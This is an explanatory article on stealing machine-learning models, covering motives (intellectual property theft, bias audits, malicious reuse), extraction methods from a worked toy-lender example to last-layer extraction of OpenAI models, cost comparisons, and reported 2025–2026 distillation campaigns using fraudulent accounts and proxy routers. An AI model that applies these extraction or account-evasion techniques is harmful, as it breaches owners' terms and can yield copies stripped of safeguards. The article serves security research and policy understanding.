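# Motives for stealing machine-learning models: theft of intellectual property, bias analysis and malicious reuse

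## What does it mean to steal a machine-learning model, and why would anyone do it?

A machine-learning model is a program that works out its answers using numbers it learned from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules a person wrote. Banks use these models to score loan applicants, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large ones. Stealing a model means getting a working copy of it without the owner's permission. People do this to have the model without paying to build it, to find out whether it treats some groups of people worse than others, or to get something they can use to do harm.

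### What a model consists of, and what it costs

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. A simple credit-scoring model may have a few dozen weights, while a large language model has billions. To train a model, the developer runs an example through it, compares its answer with the right one, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over the whole data set, often many times. The developer then saves the weights in a file. That file and the architecture (the plan of how the model combines its weights with an input) together make up the model. Anyone who has both can run the model on their own machines, inspect it and train it further.

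Most of the expense of a model comes before the model file exists. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of model stealing (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), lists what a developer needs: examples, labels (the right answers, which often only a human expert can supply), the experience to choose good training settings, and computing power for a run that may have to be repeated several times. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) mentions a Google model with 340 million weights that needed about $61,000 of hardware per training run, and adds that finding the right design and settings often costs more than training the final model.

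Staff account for much of the cost of developing the most advanced models. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, a 2024 study, added up the costs of hardware, energy and research staff over the whole development of several such models. Staff made up 29–49 per cent of the total when their company shares were counted as pay. Without the shares, staff made up 19–33 per cent, computing hardware 61–76 per cent and energy 2–7 per cent.

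Someone who takes the model file avoids all of these costs. Someone who copies the model by querying it gets labels and some of the benefit of the owner's trial and error, but still needs computing power to train the copy.

### Taking the file, or asking questions

The straightforward way to steal a model is to take the file containing its weights by breaking into the owner's systems, getting help from an insider, or downloading a leaked copy. The weights of Meta's LLaMA language model leaked online in March 2023, according to an Ars Technica report excerpted on a New Zealand mailing list in WLUG's *Phrase Of The Week*.

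Most commercial owners keep the model file private and sell access to the model through an API, an interface that takes an input and returns the model's answer. Each input a customer sends is called a query. A customer who can send queries but cannot see the weights or the training data has black-box access.

Black-box access protects a model less than it seems to, because a customer can collect thousands of inputs, record the model's answer to each, and train a new model on the pairs. This is called model extraction, and RAND's *Model Extraction* rates it as fairly easy when the owner has set no query limits or access controls. Oliynyk and colleagues trace the idea to Lowd and Meek, who in 2005 recovered the weights of simple yes-or-no classifiers by changing one feature of an input at a time until the answer flipped. Tramèr and colleagues applied it to commercial prediction APIs in 2016,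 and most of the research has come since.

Researchers have never agreed on terms for model stealing. Oliynyk and colleagues found more than half a dozen names for the attack, including "reverse-engineering", "duplication" and "mimicking", and about a dozen for the copy, including "surrogate", "substitute", "student", "clone" and "knockoff".

### Distillation, with and without permission

Extraction by training uses distillation, a standard method in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student can learn from the teacher's full set of probabilities, which normally requires access to the teacher's internals, or from the text the teacher generates, which any API customer can see. *Watermark Basins* (2026), a paper on detecting distilled language models, says that distillation through an API becomes model extraction because queries alone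 are enough to reproduce what the teacher does.

Distillation is in itself an accepted way to train models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) found it throughout the year's leading models. Google trains smaller Gemma models to match a larger one. DeepSeek trained separate experts for different fields and distilled them into a single model, DeepSeek-V4. Qwen3's developers reported that distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning (training by reward) in about a tenth of the computing time. In most of these cases, the same company owns both the teacher model and the student trained to match it.

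Distillation becomes unauthorised when someone does it to another company's model against that company's terms. The terms are narrower than a general ban. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI assigns the customer ownership of the model's output, then forbids the customer to use that output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products. Even then a customer may train a model that sorts or classifies data, provided it stays in-house. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a similar arrangement. In Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, a help page for customers, sentiment analysers and summarising tools are on the permitted list and general-purpose chatbots are on the prohibited one. (The prohibited list also has "Using Outputs as training targets for models", which is hard to square with the permission to train a summariser.)

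OpenAI's agreement also prohibits reverse engineering, which it defines to include "model extraction or stealing attacks". The only exception is where the restriction would conflict with applicable law, so the same prohibition covers a competitor and a researcher who extracts a copy to test it for discrimination.

Whether much of this counts as stealing is disputed. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on a White House memo that accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) rejects the charge of intellectual property theft, arguing that the industry widely accepts the technique, known as distillation. The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA partly accept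 that point. In their September 2026 warning about Chinese distillation campaigns, they recognised distillation as legitimate and useful in research, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, argues that some Chinese laboratories have done wrong by faking identities and manipulating APIs to expose reasoning that the developers meant to hide. Lambert would call this "jailbreaking or abuse" and fears that the phrase "distillation attack" will taint distillation, a method that academics and small companies depend on. To show how common distillation is, Lambert quotes Elon Musk, who answered "Partly" when asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

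Lambert has a stake in the matter because Ai2's own models learned partly from closed ones, and so does Anthropic, whose product the laboratories copied. The distinction is still useful, because someone who takes a file of weights takes something the owner kept from everybody, while an API customer receives only answers, which the owner sells. If the customer does wrong, it is by lying to get the answers, forcing out what the owner held back, or using the answers in a way the contract forbids.

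### Accuracy and fidelity

How good a copy has to be depends on what it is for, and researchers measure "good" in two ways. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the right answer to the task. Fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the target, mistakes included. Write $f(x)$ for the target's answer to an input $x$, $g(x)$ for the copy's answer, and $y$ for the correct one. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=\Pr[\,g(x)=y\,],\qquad \text{fidelity}=\Pr[\,g(x)=f(x)\,].$$

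Suppose a bank's model decides 100 loan applications and gets 80 of them right. A copy that repeats all 100 decisions has 80 per cent accuracy and 100 per cent fidelity. A copy that repeats the 80 right decisions and corrects 10 of the 20 mistakes has 90 per cent accuracy, but its fidelity is only 90 per cent because it disagrees with the bank's model on the 10 decisions it corrected. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates the same point with a drawing, in which a line that separates every point correctly is a less faithful copy because the target gets four of them wrong.

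Two models can also be equally accurate without making the same decisions. If each decides 80 of the 100 applications correctly, but their mistakes are all on different people, they disagree about 40 applicants.

Oliynyk and colleagues point out that fidelity is practical for an outsider to measure because it requires only the target's responses, not the right answers. But the result depends on which inputs the tester chooses. A copy may match the target on ordinary loan applications but differ on unusual ones. Jagielski and colleagues leave the choice of inputs open in their definition, to suit the copier's purpose. Later writers are not always as careful. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), a paper on defences, keeps the distinction between accuracy and fidelity but describes fidelity as agreement "even on adversarial inputs", a much harder test than agreement on everyday data.

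Functional equivalence, the highest degree of fidelity, means that the copy agrees with the target on every possible input. Even that would not give the copier the owner's actual weights. In a common type of neural network, one can double all the weights going into a neuron (one of the network's small computing units) and halve all those coming out without changing any answer. Many different sets of weights therefore behave identically. Queries cannot distinguish between them, so getting the owner's exact weights requires taking the file itself.

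These definitions come from work on classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of answers. There is seldom one correct reply for a chatbot to give, so for language models "accuracy" has to mean, more loosely, how well the copy does a task such as writing working code.

### How researchers sort the motives

Jagielski and colleagues divide people who copy models into those motivated by theft and those motivated by reconnaissance. Thieves have an economic motive, since they want the product of an expensive process that the owner paid for. According to Jagielski and Papernot, they may simply want to stop paying for the API. Thieves want an accurate model and have no reason to preserve the target model's mistakes.

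Reconnaissance is preparation for another attack. With a copy of the model, an attacker can see every weight and work out exactly how the model will respond to a change in the input. The owner's API does not offer this level of access, which is called white-box access. The attacker might look for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model err. The attacker might also try to learn whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. Both work better with a faithful copy. An adversarial example that fools the copy is more likely to fool the target if the two share weaknesses, and membership inference relies on the copy being confident and unsure on the same inputs as the original. RAND compares such a copy to a training range, where attackers can look for weak points before they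 approach the real system.

Oliynyk and colleagues make nearly the same distinction in different terms. Some copiers want to exploit the copy without the API's fees and daily caps, while others want to "open" the target for white-box attacks. The first group is slightly broader than Jagielski and colleagues' group of thieves. It includes people who may not care how well the copy answers because they want only a part of the model, such as a novel architecture to reuse on a different task.

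Both schemes describe hypothetical attackers that security researchers invent to test defences, so they are not evidence of what real copiers want. The amount of research on each motive does not show how common that motive is, either. Oliynyk and colleagues excluded from their survey papers that only use extraction as a step towards another attack, and most of the work on "opening" a model would be in those papers.

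Malicious use can also involve either scouting a target or stealing its abilities. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), another survey, notes that the holder of an extracted model can study it offline, use it to launch further attacks, or retrain it for harmful purposes, all beyond the reach of the owner's access controls. Someone who retrains a copy to help with fraud or malware wants a model that does the job well, as the thief does, but without the target's refusals and other safeguards (the training, filters and account checks that stop a model from helping with serious harm).

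Anthropic argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that models built by unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, even when the copier is a competitor who only wants a better product. If so, commercial copying can unintentionally have the same result as malicious copying.

### The auditor fits neither scheme

Someone who copies a model to check it for bias needs fidelity. Suppose the 20 mistakes made by the bank's model were all rejections of creditworthy applicants from one minority. The literal copy would reject the same 20, while the corrected copy would approve 10 of them. A rival lender would consider that an improvement, but an auditor who studied the corrected copy would report only half of the bank's actual discrimination.

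Like a reconnaissance attacker, an auditor needs a copy with high fidelity to the original model. Jagielski and colleagues observe that a functionally equivalent copy would let an adversary check whether the model has learned attributes of its inputs that are unrelated to its task. An auditor would want to make the same check, for instance to see whether a lending model has in effect learned applicants' ethnicity. The attacker uses any flaw this reveals, while the auditor exposes it so that the owner or a regulator can fix it.

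The technical literature pays little attention to people who copy models to audit them. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts attackers' goals by what they recover, from the model's behaviour to its weights, architecture and training data. It mentions in passing that exact copies are valuable for security auditing, but still classes the method as an attack. That is understandable, because a model's owner can see from a query log what someone asked but not why.

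How many queries someone can make to copy a model also depends on their motive. Each query may incur a fee and increases the risk that the owner will notice and close the account. A company hoping to save the cost of developing a model can spend heavily. Anthropic, for example, counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the campaigns it attributed to three Chinese laboratories. An auditor has no product to recoup the fees from and, working openly, must stay within the API's limits. An attacker doing reconnaissance has reason to make few queries to avoid detection, but once the copy exists, can experiment on it at almost no cost and without the owner seeing. The table's entries on queries are inferred from these incentives, not measured.

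| Motive | What the copier wants | Accuracy or fidelity | Queries affordable | Who is hurt | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of intellectual property | A product or capability without the cost of developing it | Accuracy; the target's mistakes are unwelcome | Many, so long as copying stays cheaper than building | The owner, who loses sales and a lead over rivals | The copier, and customers if prices fall |
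| Bias analysis | Evidence of how the target treats different groups | Fidelity, mistakes included | Usually few | The owner's reputation, if the audit finds bias | People the model treats unfairly; regulators |
| Malicious reuse: attacking the target | A replica on which to prepare attacks | Fidelity, above all where the target is weak | Few enough to escape notice | The owner, its users, and people whose data trained the model | The attacker |
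| Malicious reuse: using the capability | A capable model without safeguards | Accuracy; fidelity to the target's refusals is unwelcome | Depends on the attacker's means | Victims of the fraud, malware or other harm | The attacker |

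## How is a model copied, and when is that cheaper than building one?

Copying a very simple model takes three queries and some school algebra. Suppose a lender scores applicants with a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a person and turns the total into a probability. This lender's formula has two facts in it, each entered as 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the applicant has a stable income, and whether the applicant lives in district D. If $p$ is the probability of repayment that the API returns, then

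$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+w_1\cdot(\text{stable income})+w_2\cdot(\text{lives in district D}),$$

where log is the natural logarithm. The lender approves an applicant when $p$ is at least 0.5, and keeps the three numbers $b$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ secret.

A copier who knows the form of the equation has three unknowns to find. Each query gives one equation, because the copier chose the two facts and can calculate the left-hand side from the answer.

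| Stable income | Lives in D | $p$ returned | $\log(p/(1-p))$ | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.269 | −1.0 | $b=-1$ |
| 1 | 0 | 0.622 | 0.5 | $b+w_1=0.5$, so $w_1=1.5$ |
| 0 | 1 | 0.119 | −2.0 | $b+w_2=-2$, so $w_2=-1$ |

The copier can now work out the case they didn't query, an applicant with a stable income who lives in D. The total is $-1+1.5-1=-0.5$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.378. So the lender approves people with a stable income if they live outside D (0.622) and refuses them if they live inside it.

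With these three numbers, a competitor can score any applicant the way the lender does, without paying for another query or ever having seen a loan repaid. An auditor can read the effect of the address from $w_2$. Living in D divides the odds of repayment that the model assigns to an applicant by about 2.7, whatever their income. Whether that amounts to discrimination depends on who lives in D, which the formula does not record. A cheat can work out which false claims to make. An applicant in D with a stable income needs only a false address, but one without a stable income also needs a false payslip, because the address alone raises the score only to 0.269 and the payslip alone only to 0.378. The lender's log contains the same three queries whether a competitor, an auditor or a cheat sent them.

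Here the algebra saves only one query, because there are only four possible kinds of applicant. With 20 yes-or-no facts there would be over a million kinds, and 21 queries would still be enough. But the copier has to guess the form of the equation correctly, which a fourth query can help check. If the API returned something other than 0.378 for the last applicant, the lender's formula would have to contain a term the copier left out.

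Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, applied this equation-solving method to commercial services. A logistic regression with $d$ inputs has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ suitably varied queries recover it. Their test models took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the targets on every input they tried. At Google's minimum charge at the time, 50 cents per thousand queries, each copy would have cost less than 10 cents. They also copied models hosted on Amazon's live service, which they had trained in their own accounts to avoid stealing anyone else's. Copying one of these took 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes.

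The number of queries needed depends on how many inputs the formula has, not on the size of the owner's data set. Copying these weights takes the same number of queries whether the lender learned them from ten thousand loans or ten million.

Equation solving does not work on a decision tree, which uses a series of questions to sort applicants into groups and gives everyone in a group the same score. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the score returned with each answer, which is often precise enough to identify the group. They changed one fact about an applicant at a time and noted when the score changed. They needed 1,150 queries to copy a tree built on a German credit data set.

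An owner can make copying harder by returning only the decision. For the models that Tramèr and colleagues had copied by solving equations, copying from decisions alone took up to 100 times as many queries. In the lending example, the copier could not work out the weights, because many different sets of weights would produce the same one approval and three refusals. The auditor would still see that the address changes the outcome for people with a stable income.

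### Training on the answers

Larger models have too many unknowns to solve for directly, so copiers train a new model on the target's answers instead. If the API returns probabilities, the copier can use those too. Rating a photograph 70 per cent wolf and 30 per cent husky gives the new model more information than the label "wolf" alone.

Jagielski and colleagues tried this on an image classifier with 193 million weights, which its developers had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They assumed the copier had the images from the public ImageNet collection (photographs in 1,000 categories) but not the labels. After querying a tenth of the collection, about 130,000 images, their best copy was right 64.5 per cent of the time. The same method with ImageNet's own labels reached 62.5 per cent. Training on the target's answers therefore worked slightly better than training on the official labels,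 presumably because the answers reflected some of what the target had learned from the Instagram pictures. But the target itself scored 84.2 per cent, so the copy lacked most of its advantage. Querying all 1.3 million images narrowed the gap. The right answer was then among the copy's top five guesses about 94 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for the target.

A copier with plenty of unlabelled images can use far fewer queries. In another of their experiments, the target classified small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard data set with ten categories, with 95.75 per cent accuracy. Ordinary training on 4,000 of the target's answers produced a copy with 86.5 per cent accuracy. A semi-supervised method, which also learns from unlabelled images, reached 93.3 per cent with the same number of queries. This experiment made the generous assumption that the copier had all 50,000 of the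 target's training images and lacked only the labels.

Training produces a model similar to the target but never identical, however many queries the copier makes. It starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. To measure the effect, Jagielski and colleagues gave a copier the target's exact training set, a collection of clothing pictures. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4 per cent of test images. Reusing the target's random starting point and example order raised that only to 93.7 per cent, because the chips that do the arithmetic introduce small variations. On inputs of random noise, agreement was between 59 and 66 per cent. If an auditor studies a copy, six or seven decisions in every hundred may therefore reflect the copy rather than the target.

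The procedure is much the same for a language model, except that the answers are text. The copier collects prompts and the target's replies, then further trains an open-weight model to make each successive word of those replies more probable. Somebody else has already trained that model on a large part of the internet, so the copier does not have to teach it English or arithmetic. How much of the target's ability this transfers is a separate question from how much it costs, and the evidence on transfer has changed a good deal since 2023.

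### Why exact recovery stops at small networks

To match the target model on every input, a copier has to recover its weights, or a set that behaves identically. Jagielski and colleagues did this for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of neuron that outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. If the copier moves an input gradually along a line, the slope of the network's output stays constant until some neuron crosses its threshold, and then it changes. Measuring that change in each input direction gives the relative sizes of the neuron's weights. Once the copier has done this for every neuron, they can find the last layer with ordinary algebra.

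The method needs about 12 queries per weight. Copying a network of 12,500 weights took about 150,000 queries, and the copy matched the original on every test image. Copying one of 100,000 weights took 1.2 million queries, and the copy matched on 99.98 per cent of test images. The method also needs the network's raw output scores to 64-bit precision. It fails on deeper networks because the copier cannot easily tell which layer a bend comes from and cannot set the inputs of the later layers directly. Small errors in the first layer also grow in each layer after it.

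Copying also has theoretical limits. Jagielski and colleagues constructed small networks that output zero on all but a minute fraction of possible inputs. No query-based method can copy such a network without querying an input in that fraction. For image-like inputs with 256 possible values per pixel, a network only 30 neurons wide can require on the order of $256^{10}$ queries, or about $10^{24}$. Commercial models are not trained to behave this way, but the result means that anyone who promises an exact copy at a reasonable price has to assume something about the target.

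Cryptographers have since taken up the problem, treating a model's weights like a cipher's secret key, and have made more progress with deep networks than with large ones. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, recovered trained networks with four and six hidden layers using only the networks' decisions, without scores. The copies agreed with the targets on more than 98 per cent of 100,000 inputs, but those inputs were random numbers rather than the pictures the networks had learned to classify, and each layer had just 16 neurons. Depth remains an obstacle when only decisions are visible. Some neurons are almost always on, and according to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), catching one of them switching off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

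Language models seemed out of reach until 2024, when Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. At each step, such a model computes a list of hidden numbers (2,048 of them in babbage) and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for every token, or word fragment, in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the matrix's 2,048 columns. After slightly more than 2,048 queries, each new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of queries needed to reach this point reveals the model's width, which is the length of its hidden list, and the collected scores give the matrix itself, up to a change of coordinates.

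OpenAI's API returned only the highest few scores. But it let customers add a bonus to the scores of chosen tokens, and the researchers used this to work out the rest. They also found the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200, and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

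The last layer is a small part of a model, and nobody has extracted the inner layers with the same method. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) argues that a better technique would not remove the obstacle, because no number of queries can determine some of the inner weights. In a toy model whose inputs used only 8 of 64 available dimensions, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one inner matrix could change without altering any output. A copier who only wants an equivalent model does not need to recover such weights.

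Carlini and colleagues listed five reasons why the exact methods of the time could not handle a commercial language model. Such a model takes tokens rather than arbitrary numbers as input; it uses neurons other than ReLUs; it contains components such as attention, which mixes information between words; it is far larger; and its outputs have limited precision. Work in 2026 has dealt with some of these obstacles. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) analyzed attention theoretically in a simplified setting. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered a complete block with attention, modern neurons and just over a million weights. Language models stack dozens of such blocks. The extraction used less than half a query per weight and worked even when the target calculated in the low-precision 16-bit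 arithmetic that commercial models use.

Their copier already knows the architecture, can feed in any list of numbers and gets back the block's full numerical output, whereas an API customer sends text to a whole stack of blocks and gets text back. The two remaining obstacles, tokens and size, protect commercial models today, and for now anyone who wants to copy a large one has to train on its answers.

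### The cost test

Copying makes economic sense when it costs less than building. If a copier sends $N$ queries and a builder would need $M$ labelled examples, the condition is

$$N(c_{\text{query}}+c_{\text{input}})+C_{\text{train the copy}}\;<\;M(c_{\text{data}}+c_{\text{label}})+C_{\text{train from scratch}}+C_{\text{time}},$$

where each small $c$ is a cost per item and $C_{\text{time}}$ is what the extra months of development would cost the builder. For the lender's formula the left side is the price of three queries. The right side includes years of loan records, so copying wins easily.

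For other models, the saving from copying is much less certain. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) object that researchers have usually assumed savings on both data and labels without calculating them. In their example, CIFAR-10, the 60,000 pictures are practically free to collect, and labelling them through Amazon would cost 4 cents each, or $2,400. One well-known attack needs no real pictures because it generates artificial ones, but it uses 20 million queries. It would cost less than labelling only if each query cost less than $0.00012. At Google's 2016 price of 50 cents per thousand, the queries alone would cost $10,000.

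A copier can instead query the model with a smaller number of real pictures. Shafran and colleagues calculate that a copier with 5 per cent of the original data, or 3,000 pictures, breaks even at 80 cents a query, which comes to $2,400. But the copy is not worth that much, because even with 10 per cent of the data, a copier in their experiments reached only 79 per cent accuracy, against the target's 95.5 per cent.

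The semi-supervised method that Jagielski and colleagues used produces a good copy from 4,000 answers. But a builder can use the same method with 4,000 labels from Amazon, which would cost $160, or 4 cents each. The saving comes from the better training method, which is available to everybody, so copying is cheaper only if a query costs less than a 4-cent label.

Shafran and colleagues studied what makes a copier succeed. They gave simulated copiers from none to all of the target's training data and let some of them fill their quota of queries with other material, such as random images, photographs of house numbers, or (for a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another) strings of nonsense words. This filler helped copiers that had very little real data, improving accuracy by up to 50 per cent for those with 1 per cent of it. For copiers with half of the real data, it added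 at most 1.4 per cent, but they were already close to the target, with 92 per cent accuracy on images.

They then altered the target so that it gave plausible but false answers to inputs unlike its training data. This removed most of the filler's benefit, and some copiers did worse than if they had never sent it. So filler works only when the target's answers to irrelevant inputs happen to reveal something about its answers to relevant ones. A copier who cannot count on that needs either real data or an enormous number of queries.

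Last, they compared three sets of labels for the same pictures: the target's full probabilities, its final decisions alone, and the true labels. Models trained on each set were almost equally accurate and learned at the same speed. They conclude that the target is only a "labeling oracle", and often not the cheapest one on the market. They think that researchers often exaggerate the practical threat of extraction, but make an exception for fields such as medicine, where only expensive experts can label the data.

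Jagielski and colleagues found the target's answers slightly better than the true labels, probably because their target had learned from a billion pictures that the copier did not have. The targets of Shafran and colleagues had learned from the same data set whose labels their answers were compared with, which likely explains the different result. Querying a target is worthwhile to the extent that it provides information the copier cannot buy elsewhere for less.

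Compared with paying people for the same data, copying a language model saves much more than copying an image classifier. Prompts cost next to nothing, and each one returns a whole written answer, perhaps a page of working on a mathematics problem, which would take a person far longer to write than an image takes to label. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), written by an employee of the AI company Zyphra, says Chinese laboratories probably distil from models for the same reason Zyphra does: it is "vastly cheaper" than hiring people and gives much of the same quality.

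Costs reported in 2026 support this for narrow tasks. *StepGap* (2026) describes a program that checks whether each step in a chain of reasoning has evidence behind it. Its developers distilled it into a model with 7 billion weights for $8 in API fees and two hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. If the $8 covered the 1,000 steps in their distillation set, each answer cost less than a cent. Paying a person $15 an hour to label the same steps, at a minute each, would have cost $250. Training costs the same either way, so the whole saving comes from the labels, which is the part Shafran and colleagues doubted. The copy retained 87 per cent of the original's score and incurs no API fees once trained.

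*DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences, says a model's capabilities can be replicated with a few thousand queries for tens of dollars, which is again about a cent an answer. The figure appears in the introduction as a reason for concern, and "capabilities" should be read as a particular skill. Copying the general reasoning of a leading model takes far more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that works through problems at length before it answers. At that volume, each dollar a provider charges per million tokens adds $4,000 to the bill. A company that would otherwise spend $1 million on expert-written solutions would break even at $250 per million tokens.

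### What a language model gains from imitation

A cheap copy is of little use if it performs poorly, and in 2023 there was good reason to expect that it would. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to imitate ChatGPT. They did not need the API, because users had posted so many conversations online. They collected about 50,000 dialogues, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. They then trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of this data.

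About 70 paid raters compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70 per cent of the best copy's answers as equal or better. But on automatic tests of factual knowledge, exam questions and programming, the copies were no better than the open models they had started from, and more imitation data sometimes made them worse.

The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, ChatGPT and the best copy both gave an overview and then a tidy list of differences. ChatGPT's list was mostly right, but the copy's was entirely wrong. Raters with little time or no specialist knowledge could easily miss the errors.

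Two other results from the same experiments have held up better than the claim in the paper's title. Imitation worked well for a single skill, with 6,000 question-and-answer pairs about facts from Wikipedia bringing a copy close to ChatGPT on that kind of question. Starting from a stronger open model helped far more than adding imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT in general would take either better base models or an enormous and much more varied set of answers.

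Copiers now have far more data and much better open models to start from. The 4 billion tokens in Epoch AI's estimate are more than 25 times the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used. When developers distilled DeepSeek-R1 into open Qwen models, the gains went well beyond style. The student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8 per cent, and 62.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, against R1's 71.5 per cent.

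Smaller students did worse, by an amount that depended on the test. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 83.9 per cent on an easier mathematics benchmark where R1 scored 97.3, but only 28.9 per cent on AIME. Someone who looked only at the easier test would think it was a nearly complete copy.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation lets a laboratory approach the abilities of a leading model with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less, which is roughly the disadvantage that Chinese and open-model companies face. It rightly calls the evidence patchy. Part of that evidence is that people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, but the ChatGPT experiment had shown that such preferences can reveal little about ability. Epoch AI expects distillation to save much more computing power when a laboratory wants to copy only a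 single narrow skill.

*Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) reports similar results for a narrow skill, predicting which parts of a text readers will pay attention to. The researchers had five proprietary models score 10,000 documents, then trained an open model with 8 billion weights on the combined scores. It kept 90 per cent of the five models' combined advantage over a simple baseline and matched the best individual model. A smaller model with 150 million weights kept 63 per cent.

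Very small models, however, still copy a larger model's style more easily than its abilities. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes a student model with under a billion weights that learned text summarisation from a larger model. Training closed 92 per cent of the initial gap between student and teacher in summary length, but 12 per cent of the gap in faithfulness to the source. Every example shows how long a summary should be, but writing a faithful one requires understanding the source, which may be beyond a model of that size.

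Owners have tried to make their models' answers less useful for training copies, chiefly by showing customers a summary instead of the model's full reasoning. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, found that student models still gained some ability from commercial models' summaries. They also tested defences that deliberately distort the teacher's output. These appear effective against a student that weights all examples equally, but a student that gives more weight to the most useful examples ends up about 50 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, without extra queries.

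But answers are only part of what makes a leading model good. The Zyphra author describes distilled data as mostly a starting point and attributes the real leaps in ability to a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems that a program can check and training strengthens whatever worked. Epoch AI also expects copiers to need that stage, along with the computing power and practice problems it requires. Distillation therefore removes much of the cost of written examples but leaves most of the cost of reinforcement learning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distilling can speed up progress a lot in one targeted area, but describes the impact of the campaigns against Claude as "very mixed".

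A copier can also fall behind, because it can't query the target until the target exists, and the owner keeps working while the copier trains. Epoch AI assumes a three-month training run and notes that an owner can also keep its strongest model for itself or for selected customers.

A copy can still surpass the original at some tasks. The White House memo of April 2026 asserted that models built by unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but no longer always holds, and gives the cybersecurity abilities of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. A copier who wants accuracy can train on the target's answers and then on problems of their own, after which the target's mistakes no longer limit the copy.

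## What do the campaigns against leading language models show about motive?

Since 2025, American AI companies and the US government have accused several Chinese developers of copying models such as Claude and GPT on a huge scale. The accused companies have said little in reply, so their motives have to be inferred from what they asked the models to do.

### The accusations, from R1 to September 2026

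OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in early 2025, after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. Interconnects recounts that OpenAI said DeepSeek had manipulated OpenAI's API into revealing the models' reasoning, which customers do not normally see. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House select committee on China. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, the memo said that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had developed ways to reach OpenAI's models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers for distillation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reported that OpenAI thought the answers were for the next generation of R1.

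In the same month, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that looked like an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google did not name a culprit. It had blocked extraction attempts throughout 2025 and, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, attributed them to private companies and researchers around the world, not to government-sponsored hacking groups.

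Anthropic gave the first figures for named companies on 23 February. Of the 16 million exchanges it counted, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000.

The US government took up the matter in April. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported that after the White House memo, the State Department sent its posts abroad a cable naming the same three companies. Fudan University sees the cable as the United States extending a domestic policy into its diplomacy.

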